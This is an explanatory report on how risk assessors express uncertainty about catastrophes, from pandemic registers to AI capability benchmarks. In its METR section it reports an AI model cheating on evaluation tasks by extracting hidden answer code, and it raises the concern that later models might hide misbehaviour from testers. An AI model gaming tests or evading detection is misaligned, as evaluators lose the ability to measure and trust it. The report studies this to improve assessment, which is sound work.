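# How institutions should represent uncertainty in catastrophic risk assessment

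## What catastrophic risk assessments say and why they are uncertain

A catastrophic risk assessment describes how a very large harm could happen, how likely it is and how much damage it would do, for someone who has to act on that information. Governments commission these assessments for pandemics, reactor accidents, climate change and power grid failures, and companies that develop advanced AI models now publish their own. The institution that produces the assessment (the assessing body) is usually separate from the person or body that acts on it (the decision-maker), although an AI developer often plays both roles. A minister or regulator can rarely redo the work behind an assessment, so they depend on the document to show how far to trust its findings. Most catastrophes have few or no past cases that anyone could use to check the figures.

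### What assessing bodies hand over

Climate scientists mostly report their findings in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that reviews climate research for governments. In its 2021 report on the physical science, it expressed "medium confidence" that the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, will not collapse abruptly before 2100. "Medium" is one level on a scale that the panel defines in advance. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel for AI too.

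National risk offices describe a scenario for each risk and rate its likelihood and impact. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of its National Security Risk Assessment and covers 95 risks. For each, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then place the scenario in one of five likelihood bands and one of five impact bands. A pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill gets a likelihood of 5–25% over five years and the top impact band, "catastrophic".

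Nuclear engineers work with explicit probabilities. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reproduces a table from a hearing on moving spent reactor fuel a thousand miles by train. The chance that an accident on the journey exposes at least one person to the smallest dose in the table is about one in 85,000 (1.17 × 10⁻⁵). The chance that at least a hundred people receive ten thousand times that dose is about one in a million.

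Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that public attempts to estimate AI risk consist largely of measurements of what models can do. For example, a developer might report a model's score on a set of hacking tasks without estimating how likely an attack is or how much harm it would cause.

What a decision-maker can do with a risk assessment depends on its form. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst writing for the Hoover Institution, points out that qualitative assessments generally conclude with adjectives, calling a risk "small" or bigger than another, while quantitative ones can describe the full range of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

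### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

Kaplan and Garrick supply the definition on which much of this work rests. A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Each scenario *s* thus comes with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the complete set of these triplets:

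R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

To illustrate the definition with invented figures, suppose a country faces three possible pandemics over the next five years, of which at most one can happen.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Deaths | Chance of at least this many deaths | Likelihood × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 20,000 | 13.5% | 2,000 |
| Severe | 3% | 200,000 | 3.5% | 6,000 |
| Extreme | 0.5% | 2,000,000 | 0.5% | 10,000 |

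Plotting the fourth column against the third gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. They object to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it reduces the curve to one number, and they prefer "probability *and* consequence". Here the single number is 18,000 deaths, which matches none of the three scenarios and makes the country's position look the same as a certain loss of 18,000 lives. Extremes matter so much because, as the last column shows, more than half of the expected deaths come from the scenario with a likelihood of 0.5%. An assessing body that drops this scenario as too unlikely leaves out most of the expected harm.

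Any list of accident scenarios has gaps. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 assessment of accidents at commercial reactors, argued that such a list is always finite and that the scenarios to worry about are those the analysts missed. Kaplan and Garrick accept that the method has this limit but not that it counts against building reactors, since a risk analysis of any alternative would have the same weakness. They propose adding a scenario called "other" and estimating its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, which in this case is that no unlisted scenario has occurred yet.

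The device forces the analyst to put a figure on the gap, which is better than saying nothing about it, but it does less to make that figure reliable. When the record is short, the answer depends mainly on what the analyst believed beforehand, and years without an event don't show how much damage an unimagined scenario would do.

### Four kinds of uncertainty in one pandemic

The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2026) counts four influenza pandemics in the last hundred years, at irregular intervals. If pandemics occur at random at a steady rate of four a century, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

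Even someone who knew that rate exactly could not know whether a pandemic will occur in the next five years. This is *aleatory uncertainty*, which comes from chance variation and would remain even with more knowledge. What counts as chance is partly a matter of choice, since a virologist who could monitor every poultry farm would treat some of what this calculation leaves to chance as knowable.

Four cases give only a rough estimate of the rate of pandemics. An assessor who starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, and then updates on the four cases, gets a 90% interval (a range that the assessor gives a 90% chance of containing the true value) of roughly two to nine pandemics a century. That range implies a 9% to 37% chance of at least one pandemic over five years. This is *epistemic uncertainty*. It comes from a lack of knowledge, so more evidence, such as older records, could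 reduce it.

Both calculations assume that the rate is constant and that pandemics occur independently of one another. *Model uncertainty* is doubt about whether a model's structure fits the world, rather than doubt about its inputs. There is reason for such doubt here because UKHSA attributes 60–80% of emerging infections to animal sources and describes contact between people, animals and their environments as increasing and changing. If the rate has changed, an interval computed from the past century may be too narrow, too high or too low. The count also omits all coronaviruses, including COVID-19.

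Under *deep uncertainty*, experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. "Disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a future pandemic from a currently unknown pathogen, comes close to this. In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) left Disease X unrated because it did not consider its method appropriate for an entirely hypothetical threat. It expected, but did not guarantee, that such a disease would resemble one of the scenarios it had rated. A month later the UK Government's risk register used a similar method to put the likelihood of pandemics, including Disease X, at 5–25%. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the register's range applies to one scenario with a stated infection rate. Still, someone who read only the register would not learn that UKHSA had declined to rate Disease X.

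### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an outcome is. Confidence is how well evidence and expert agreement support a finding, including a finding about likelihood. An assessor can be highly confident that an outcome is improbable, or have very little confidence in a claim that it is probable.

UKHSA rates confidence separately from likelihood and impact. It places each scenario on a grid of likelihood and impact, and uses arrows to show how far off the position might be. A high-confidence rating has no arrow, a moderate-confidence rating has an arrow that crosses one boundary between bands, and a low-confidence rating has an arrow that crosses two. Each likelihood band is about five times the one below it, so a low-confidence rating covers a very wide range of probabilities. An earlier British government risk assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), also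 treats impact, likelihood and confidence as three steps.

Confidence ratings are still easy to misread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published a national risk assessment entry on pandemic influenza in which officials claimed "high confidence in the overall assessment" and cited a large body of knowledge. They also warned that pandemics significantly worse than their scenario were possible. These statements are compatible because the confidence concerned the assessment of that scenario, but a minister reading quickly could easily have taken it as confidence that nothing worse would happen.

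Kaplan and Garrick remark that when an analyst presents a risk curve, someone invariably asks how confident the analyst is in it. To answer, they first separate two ideas that are both called probability. *Frequency* is how often something would happen over many trials, and *probability* is a degree of belief. An analyst who is unsure of the frequency can assign a probability to each value it might take. The single risk curve then becomes a family of curves, from which a reader can find, for example, an upper limit on the frequency of accidents that the analyst is 90% sure is correct.

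For example, two assessors each give a new type of reactor a 1% chance of a serious accident over its lifetime. The first has a long record from near-identical plants and is sure that the frequency is close to 1%. The second is guessing. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the design is sound and will never have such an accident, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw that will cause a serious accident in 10% of plants.

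The two figures imply the same risk for a single plant but not for a fleet of 100. The first assessor should put the probability of at least one accident in the fleet at about 63%. The second should put it at only about 10%, but should expect ten accidents on average if the flaw exists. After one accident, the first assessor's estimate for each remaining plant stays near 1%, while the second's rises to 10%. The second would also gain a great deal from inspecting the design before anyone builds the other 99 plants, but a decision-maker who sees only "1%" has no reason to order an inspection.

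### Why catastrophes leave assessors with so little to go on

Catastrophes have few precedents, and the worst outcomes, in which humanity no longer exists, can have none. People tend to judge probability by how often something has happened before. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) notes that this leads them to give too little weight to such outcomes.

The harm is also concentrated in the rarest and largest events, which rating scales are worst at telling apart. UKHSA's top score for fatalities starts at 5,001 deaths, so its coronavirus scenario, with 100,000 deaths in the first year, gets the same score as a pandemic that killed five million people would. The top score for economic cost starts in the tens of billions of pounds, while the agency's influenza scenario costs £1.9 trillion. Such a scale is useful for comparing a heatwave with an Ebola outbreak,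 but it can't distinguish between two disasters in the top band, even if one is a hundred times worse.

Catastrophic risk assessors also lack feedback on their estimates. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the outcome the next day, and after a few hundred forecasts can check whether it rained on about 70% of such days. An engineer who puts the yearly chance of a reactor accident at one in 10,000 learns almost nothing from fifty years without an accident. The chance of fifty accident-free years is 99.5% if the engineer is right, and still 95% if the true risk is ten times higher. If a warning leads to effective precautions, the absence of a disaster may even look like evidence that the warning was wrong.

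Informative feedback, when it arrives, tends to be the catastrophe itself. Between late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in government, international bodies, civil society and the private sector. Several said that governance of catastrophic risk is highly reactive and that better systems appear only after a disaster of some size. The researchers chose this small sample through their contacts, so it cannot show how common the view is, but they found the view across different institutions and technologies.

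Some hazards also change faster than a record of them can build up. The UK Government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious threats, such as cyber attacks, over only two, because these threats change much more quickly. The problem is more severe for AI, where Touzet and colleagues attribute the uncertainty largely to lack of knowledge. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often lack access to the models' internals. Even the developers don't fully know how a model works, because they create it by fitting an enormous number of variables to data. Behaviour they observe in a laboratory may not carry over to other settings.

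### Three distinctions

The first distinction is between a model and the world. A probability computed from a model is conditional on that model, and someone who forgets this will treat every scenario missing from the model as impossible. Kaplan and Garrick report that the main criticism in an official review of the Reactor Safety Study concerned the uncertainty of its risk curves. But the International Risk Governance Council, an independent body that studies how institutions handle risk, warns in *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009) that relying too little on formal models can be as much of a problem as relying on them too much.

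People also misread what metrics measure. Touzet and colleagues insist that an AI model's capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output, because the score does not cover who would misuse the AI model, against what target, or how. A decision-maker who treats the score as the risk may be alarmed by a high score when no attacker could cause the harm, or take a low score as proof of safety when the test only missed the relevant ability.

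Finally, the strength of the evidence for a claim does not depend on the standing of whoever makes it. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", appeared in British cattle in 1986. The International Risk Governance Council recounts that expert groups had too little evidence to rule out harm to human health and could conclude only that it was "unlikely". Authorities nevertheless told the public repeatedly that British beef was safe, with no new evidence to justify the greater certainty, even as signs grew that the disease could pass to cats and pigs. By September 2009 the human form of the disease had killed 165 people. The Council judges that the reassurances created additional risk and added to the economic and social harm, though it does not blame them for all of the damage.

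### The order of the work

An assessing body first defines the risk and establishes what its measurements can show about it. It then records its assumptions, allows for the chance that its model is wrong, and consults experts where data are lacking. Next it must choose whether to give a number, a range, a scenario or no estimate, and word its findings so that a busy reader does not think they are more certain than they are. It must also keep the evidence for each finding separate from the rank of the person who endorses it. The decision-maker must then act while much remains uncertain, and someone should later check whether the practice has worked, as far as rare events allow.

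## Defining the risk and what a measurement shows about it

Two people who give different probabilities for "an AI catastrophe" may not disagree, because they may have different events in mind. An institution has to define the event it is assessing before it can estimate the event's probability or judge whether a test result is relevant.

### The parts of a usable definition

A usable definition of a risk includes the event, its minimum severity, the period, the population at risk and the conditions on which the estimate depends. "The risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks" names only a vague event. An assessor could instead estimate the probability that, between January 2027 and December 2031, criminals using AI tools cause at least £10 billion of losses to British organisations in a single attack, if AI developers keep their present safeguards. In 2032 someone could check whether such an attack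 happened, though people might still argue about how much the AI tools contributed.

Each part of the definition can change the probability substantially. At a constant rate, a 10% chance over five years is equivalent to about 2% over one year or 65% over fifty, so the figure means little without its period. Extending the population from Britain to the world raises the probability, and so does lowering the threshold to £1 billion.

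It is easy to leave out the conditions a risk estimate assumes. An estimate that assumes present safeguards is of little use to a regulator who needs to know what happens if a company removes them. For AI, the conditions also include whatever people connect the model to. A model that can only answer questions poses different risks from the same model with permission to run code on the internet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on whole AI systems, including their tools and interfaces, rather than on models alone.

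### What "18 of 24" means in the Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and may revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments add no AI-specific protections. "Dangerous capabilities" had the highest average, at 21.5%.

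The study defines the period precisely, but the events much less precisely. Its 24 risks are categories, and some describe causes of harm rather than harms. "Competitive dynamics", for example, means developers or states racing to release AI systems. Some categories also overlap. The researchers accept that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

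An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved any one of three harms: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. Taken literally, the first two thresholds equate a death with $100,000, and the researchers acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. A minister who takes "catastrophic" to mean a million deaths may therefore be imagining something much less likely than what the experts rated.

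The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year. After the change, a $50 billion loss no longer fit any level on the scale. They also note that forecasters in earlier tournaments gave far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, for catastrophes defined by a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths. Different people answered those questions, so the higher threshold may not explain the whole gap.

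The severity scale leaves out direct harm to animals and to AI systems. The researchers described each of their two scenarios in a single sentence to avoid steering the answers, so different experts may have imagined different policies. Under "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the figure for dangerous capabilities falls to 12% and only five risks stay above 10%.

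The headline is therefore about averages. Suppose that 80 of 100 experts give a risk a 2% chance of catastrophe and the other 20 give it 45%. The average is 10.6%, which none of them gave as an estimate. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, so an average near 10% need not mean that most of them gave estimates near 10%. The number of experts who rated each risk also varied, from 34 to 163.

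The headline also does not give the probability that at least one catastrophe will happen. If each of the 18 risks had a probability of exactly 10%, the probability of at least one would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. The researchers did not assess this combined probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

They also describe their percentages as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The sample may also be biased, because 163 of the 826 experts invited through the two channels the team could track completed the survey, and people who worry more about AI may have been more willing to take part. The study is good evidence that many specialists take these outcomes seriously, but much weaker evidence of how often they would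 occur.

### From a test score to harm

The capability scores AI developers publish are only inputs to an estimate of risk, as Touzet and colleagues insist. Getting from such a score to a claim about harm takes several inferences, and each needs an assumption that the test does not establish.

| Inference | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From score to capability | The test measures the skill in its name, and the model neither cheats nor holds back | The model saw the answers in training, or the testers gave it poor tools |
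| From capability to use | People who want to do harm can get the model and apply the skill outside the test | Safeguards block them, or real tasks are messier than test tasks |
| From use to harm | Attempts succeed against real targets, and would have failed or done less damage without the AI | Defenders stop the attack, or the attackers did not need the AI |

Some of these failures make the risk look larger than it is, and others make it look smaller. A score overstates the capability of a model that memorised the answers and understates that of a model tested with poor tools. An assessor who only calls the score "imperfect" does not tell the decision-maker which way to adjust it.

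For the later inferences, cybersecurity analysts have a framework called Factor Analysis of Information Risk. Jackson and colleagues describe how it divides the risk into how often attackers try, how vulnerable their targets are, and how much loss each success causes. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers make 20 serious attempts a year on a country's power grid, that 1% succeed, and that one success in ten causes a long blackout. The country can expect 20 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.02 long blackouts a year, or one every fifty years.

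If an AI model triples the success rate, the country can expect a long blackout about every 17 years. If the model also attracts enough new attackers to triple the number of attempts, and they are just as successful, the interval falls to five or six years. A hacking test may help an analyst estimate the success rate, but not the number of attempts.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long worried about inferring capability from test scores, because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. Their term for how well a test measures what it is said to measure is *construct validity*. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare language models.

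A benchmark consists of the phenomenon it is meant to capture, the task it sets and the metric that scores the answers. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. A high score supports a claim about mathematical reasoning only if the problems represent that reasoning well and nothing else explains the score.

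Bean and colleagues narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences to 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed those papers. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because they cover qualities such as "harmlessness" that people define in different ways. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

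The choice of questions can also distort a score. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam would not predict its accuracy on problems with larger numbers.

The review's percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A benchmark may also be good even if its paper offers no evidence of validity. But decision-makers can't assume that a benchmark in a risk assessment is valid, so the assessing body should explain why it trusts the benchmark.

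Some of that evidence comes from comparing tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together (convergent validity). The scores should also follow one another more closely than they follow scores on tests of other skills (discriminant validity). Risk assessors most need to know whether a score predicts what happens outside the test, which is much harder to establish when the outcome is a rare disaster.

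Even a valid benchmark may only rank models. If one model scores 60% and another 40%, the gap in ability could be small or large, depending on how many questions happen to fall between the two models' abilities in difficulty. The scores show which model is better, but not how fast AI is improving.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried to give the scale a natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the length of task AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

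METR pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and the "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A simple way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

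where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a value that keeps the arithmetic simple, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. Its 99% horizon is only about 7 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

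The right success rate depends on the harm in question. A company that lets an AI model run a chemical plant needs it to succeed nearly every time. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, four attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time, but attempts are not independent, and repetition doesn't help with a task that the model always fails. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

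METR also warns that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone familiar with it. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a professional's work for a day.

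The best models have become difficult to measure. To find a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 too few remained. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Since May 2026 METR has marked values above 16 hours as unreliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, exposed another problem. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then calculated the 50% horizon in different ways:

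| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Well beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. Discarding the attempts in which it cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Whether to count cheating as a failure or a success depends on what the assessor wants to know. It is a failure if the assessor is asking whether the model can do long software projects as instructed. If the concern is that models will break out of their restrictions, successful cheating is evidence of a relevant skill, though the 270-hour figure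 does not measure that skill.

METR considered none of the figures robust. Instead, it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. An assessing body that quoted only "11.3 hours" would omit both the choice behind that number and the evidence for METR's conclusion.

Later evaluations rely less on a single scale. In September 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks to examine whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, the model's developer. METR stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Two months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot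 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, AI models designed new evaluations and METR's staff judged none of these useful, a weakness that the older tasks could not have revealed.

Company data also help test whether measured capability carries over to actual use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided in March and 46% in October. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on the company's own work, well below METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

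*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, argues from such data that METR's chart and the forecasts that extend it badly overstate what AI can do in real research. The gap is a good reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary work. Its size is less certain, because the two organisations tested different tasks and METR says its human times are probably too long for someone who knows the project. OpenAI's figures are also its own estimates, and because they doubled in seven months, they give little reason to think progress is slow.

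### When a test finds nothing

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether AI capability in biology translates into practical use. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus. Some could use language models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

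Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, which is too few to conclude that AI gave novices no help. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. When the researchers used a statistical model to pool results across the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI somewhat hindering novices to AI more than doubling their chance of success.

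Absence of evidence becomes evidence of absence only when the test would probably have found the effect. Suppose an assessor starts with a 30% probability that AI doubles the completion rate and a 70% probability that it has no effect. She then learns that a trial with a one in four chance of detecting the doubling found nothing significant. With the usual 5% rate of false alarms, Bayes' theorem gives

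0.30 × 0.75 / (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 25%

so the result should barely change her mind. If the trial had a 95% chance of detecting a doubling, the same result would reduce her probability to about 2%.

The trial is still strong evidence against a tenfold uplift for these novices on these tasks, which someone who had looked only at models' scores on biology tests might well have expected. But it doesn't show how much the same models would help a trained biologist, or how much later models would help anyone. OpenAI's research figures doubled within seven months, and although they don't concern biology, they show how quickly a result about one generation of models can go out of date. An assessing body that reports such a trial should state the smallest effect the trial could reliably have detected, and which models and people it covered.

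A clean result is even harder to interpret when the model may recognise that it is being tested. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A pass provides almost no evidence of safety if a dangerous model would pass the test nearly as often as a safe one.

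### Whether an imperfect metric is better than none

The people who build these tests know their defects, and METR itself publishes most of the warnings above. The case for using the tests anyway is that decision-makers will form a view of AI regardless, and without a metric they may rely on a striking anecdote or a company's marketing, which nobody can check or correct.

METR's time horizon shows that a rough measure can be useful. The paper that introduced it put the best models of the time at around 110 minutes, and by February 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. Even the bottom of that estimate's interval, 5 hours, is well above 110 minutes. A government could therefore conclude that AI models were improving quickly at software tasks, but not whether progress had recently accelerated. Lee argues that the latest estimates were too noisy to distinguish real acceleration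 from a statistical artefact.

The argument therefore holds when the decision depends on something the metric gets roughly right, such as the ranking of two models or the direction of a trend. It also helps to know which way the metric errs. If testers gave a model poor tools but were otherwise careful, its score is a reasonable lower limit on what it can do. If the model may also have cheated, the score could be too high or too low, and a decision-maker can't use it as a limit.

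A weak test can do harm when people treat its result as permission to drop precautions. A government with no data on whether AI helps novices to build viruses might keep its precautions until it knew more. If it read a trial result of "5.2% against 6.6%" as proof that AI gives no help, it might drop them, and would then be worse off than if nobody had run the trial.

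## Recording assumptions and finding which ones matter

Every inference from a test score to a claim about harm needs an assumption, and so does most of the work that follows. An *assumption register* is a maintained list of what an assessment takes for granted, with the support for each item and the sign that would overturn it. A good entry also names whoever made the assumption and the results that depend on it. Suppose an AI developer relies on the laboratory trial with 153 novices to justify light safeguards on its models' biology skills. Its entry might look like this:

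| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Language models give novices too little practical help to change the risk of a home-made virus |
| Support | One randomised trial with models from mid-2025, which could not rule out a doubling of novices' success |
| Made by | The analyst who wrote the threat estimate, with the date |
| What depends on it | The estimated number of capable attackers, and the decision not to restrict access |
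| Sign that would overturn it | A trial with newer models in which novices succeed at least twice as often |

When a new trial comes out a year later, anyone with this entry can see which estimates and decisions to reconsider. The entry also records, next to the claim, how weak its support is, which a summary would probably leave out.

### Finding the assumptions

People rarely notice their most important assumptions. US military doctrine, quoted in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall 2011), distinguishes facts, which planners know to be true, from assumptions, which they only suppose to be true. In a finished document the two often look the same. For example, the statement "Patients are infectious only when they have symptoms" could be a laboratory finding or a guess.

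RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for this problem while helping the US Army to plan up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, define an assumption as a claim about the future that underlies an organisation's present plans or operations. It is important if its failure would significantly change them. The method has five steps:

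1. List the important assumptions, using documents, interviews and observation to find the unwritten ones.
2. Decide how far ahead the plan looks, and identify plausible events in that period that would break each assumption.
3. Choose *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define *shaping actions*, which try to make an assumption hold, or to make it fail if that would be welcome.
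5. Define *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

For example, a hospital may assume that it can buy masks from abroad during an epidemic. New export restrictions in a supplier country would be a signpost. A long-term contract with the supplier would be a shaping action, and a stockpile would be a hedging action. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, concentrates on assumptions that are both "load-bearing" and vulnerable. The hospital's assumption that it will have running water is load-bearing but much less likely to fail.

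Intelligence analysts use a shorter exercise, the *key assumptions check*. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) tells analysts to write down their current conclusion and then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to hold. They then ask why each premise must be true and what might undermine it. One of the primer's examples is the series of sniper attacks around Washington in 2002, when police searched for a white van because of witness reports, but the two killers were driving a blue car.

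Modellers make further assumptions as they build a model. Someone who maps flood risk has to choose which past floods to fit, how to represent the river channel and which uncertainties to leave out. In 2018 guidance, the hydrologist Keith Beven and his colleagues recommend that modellers discuss such choices with the people who will use the results, and record the choices in an audit trail that later reviewers can question. The three methods start from a plan, a conclusion and a model respectively, so they are likely to turn up different assumptions.

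### Grading a number with NUSAP

Many assumptions in a risk assessment are numbers, and a number looks the same whether it comes from a thousand observations or three. NUSAP, a notation that Funtowicz and Ravetz set out in *The NUSAP Categories* (1990) and related work, records each number together with information about its quality. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree.

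Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that she chairs, reproduces a figure suitable for an example. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that the chance of a pandemic in any given year was 3%, "based on 3 pandemics in the 20th century". In NUSAP the figure could look like this:

| Item | What it records | Entry for the 3% |
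|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The figure | 3 |
| Unit | What the figure counts | % chance per year that a pandemic begins |
| Spread | How inexact the figure is | About 1.4% to 7.5% (90% interval) |
| Assessment | An expert judgement of how reliable the figure is | Fair for influenza, poor for pandemics of every kind |
| Pedigree | How people arrived at the figure | 8 out of 16 |

The spread is calculated in the same way as the range of two to nine pandemics a century, but from three cases instead of four. It covers only the inexactness that comes from having so few events. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the assessment adds a judgement about the number's reliability, and the pedigree adds a systematic review of how people produced it.

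A common form of pedigree scores several criteria from 0 to 4. One defensible scoring of the 3% is:

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy (how close the measure is to what the assessor wants to know) | 2 | The three pandemics were all influenza, but the figure stands for any pandemic |
| Empirical basis | 3 | They are direct observations, but there are only three |
| Method | 2 | Dividing events by years is a familiar method but assumes a constant rate |
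| Validation | 1 | The one influenza pandemic between 2001 and 2018 fits 3% a year, but also fits much higher and lower rates |

Another assessor might reasonably give different scores. The reasons for the scores are more useful than the total, because a number with three good scores and a zero for validation could also total 8 or more. Costanza and Funtowicz (1992) proposed rules for carrying such grades through a calculation, so that a result reflects the quality of its inputs.

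Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment*, applied NUSAP in four case studies of varying complexity. They concluded that it works for complex models as well as simple calculations, and for assumptions as well as parameters. NUSAP's inventors, Funtowicz and Ravetz, were among the researchers, so this is mainly the inventors' own evidence that people can use the system. It doesn't show that NUSAP improves decisions.

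### Finding which assumptions change the answer

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing the inputs or assumptions of a calculation to see how much the result changes. For example, an assessor wants to know the expected deaths a year from a type of disease outbreak. She multiplies three invented factors and gives a 90% interval for each:

| Factor | 90% interval | Median | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
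| Outbreaks a year | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.032 | One sixth |
| People infected per outbreak | 100,000 to 10 million | 1 million | Two thirds |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected | 1 to 10 | 3.2 | One sixth |

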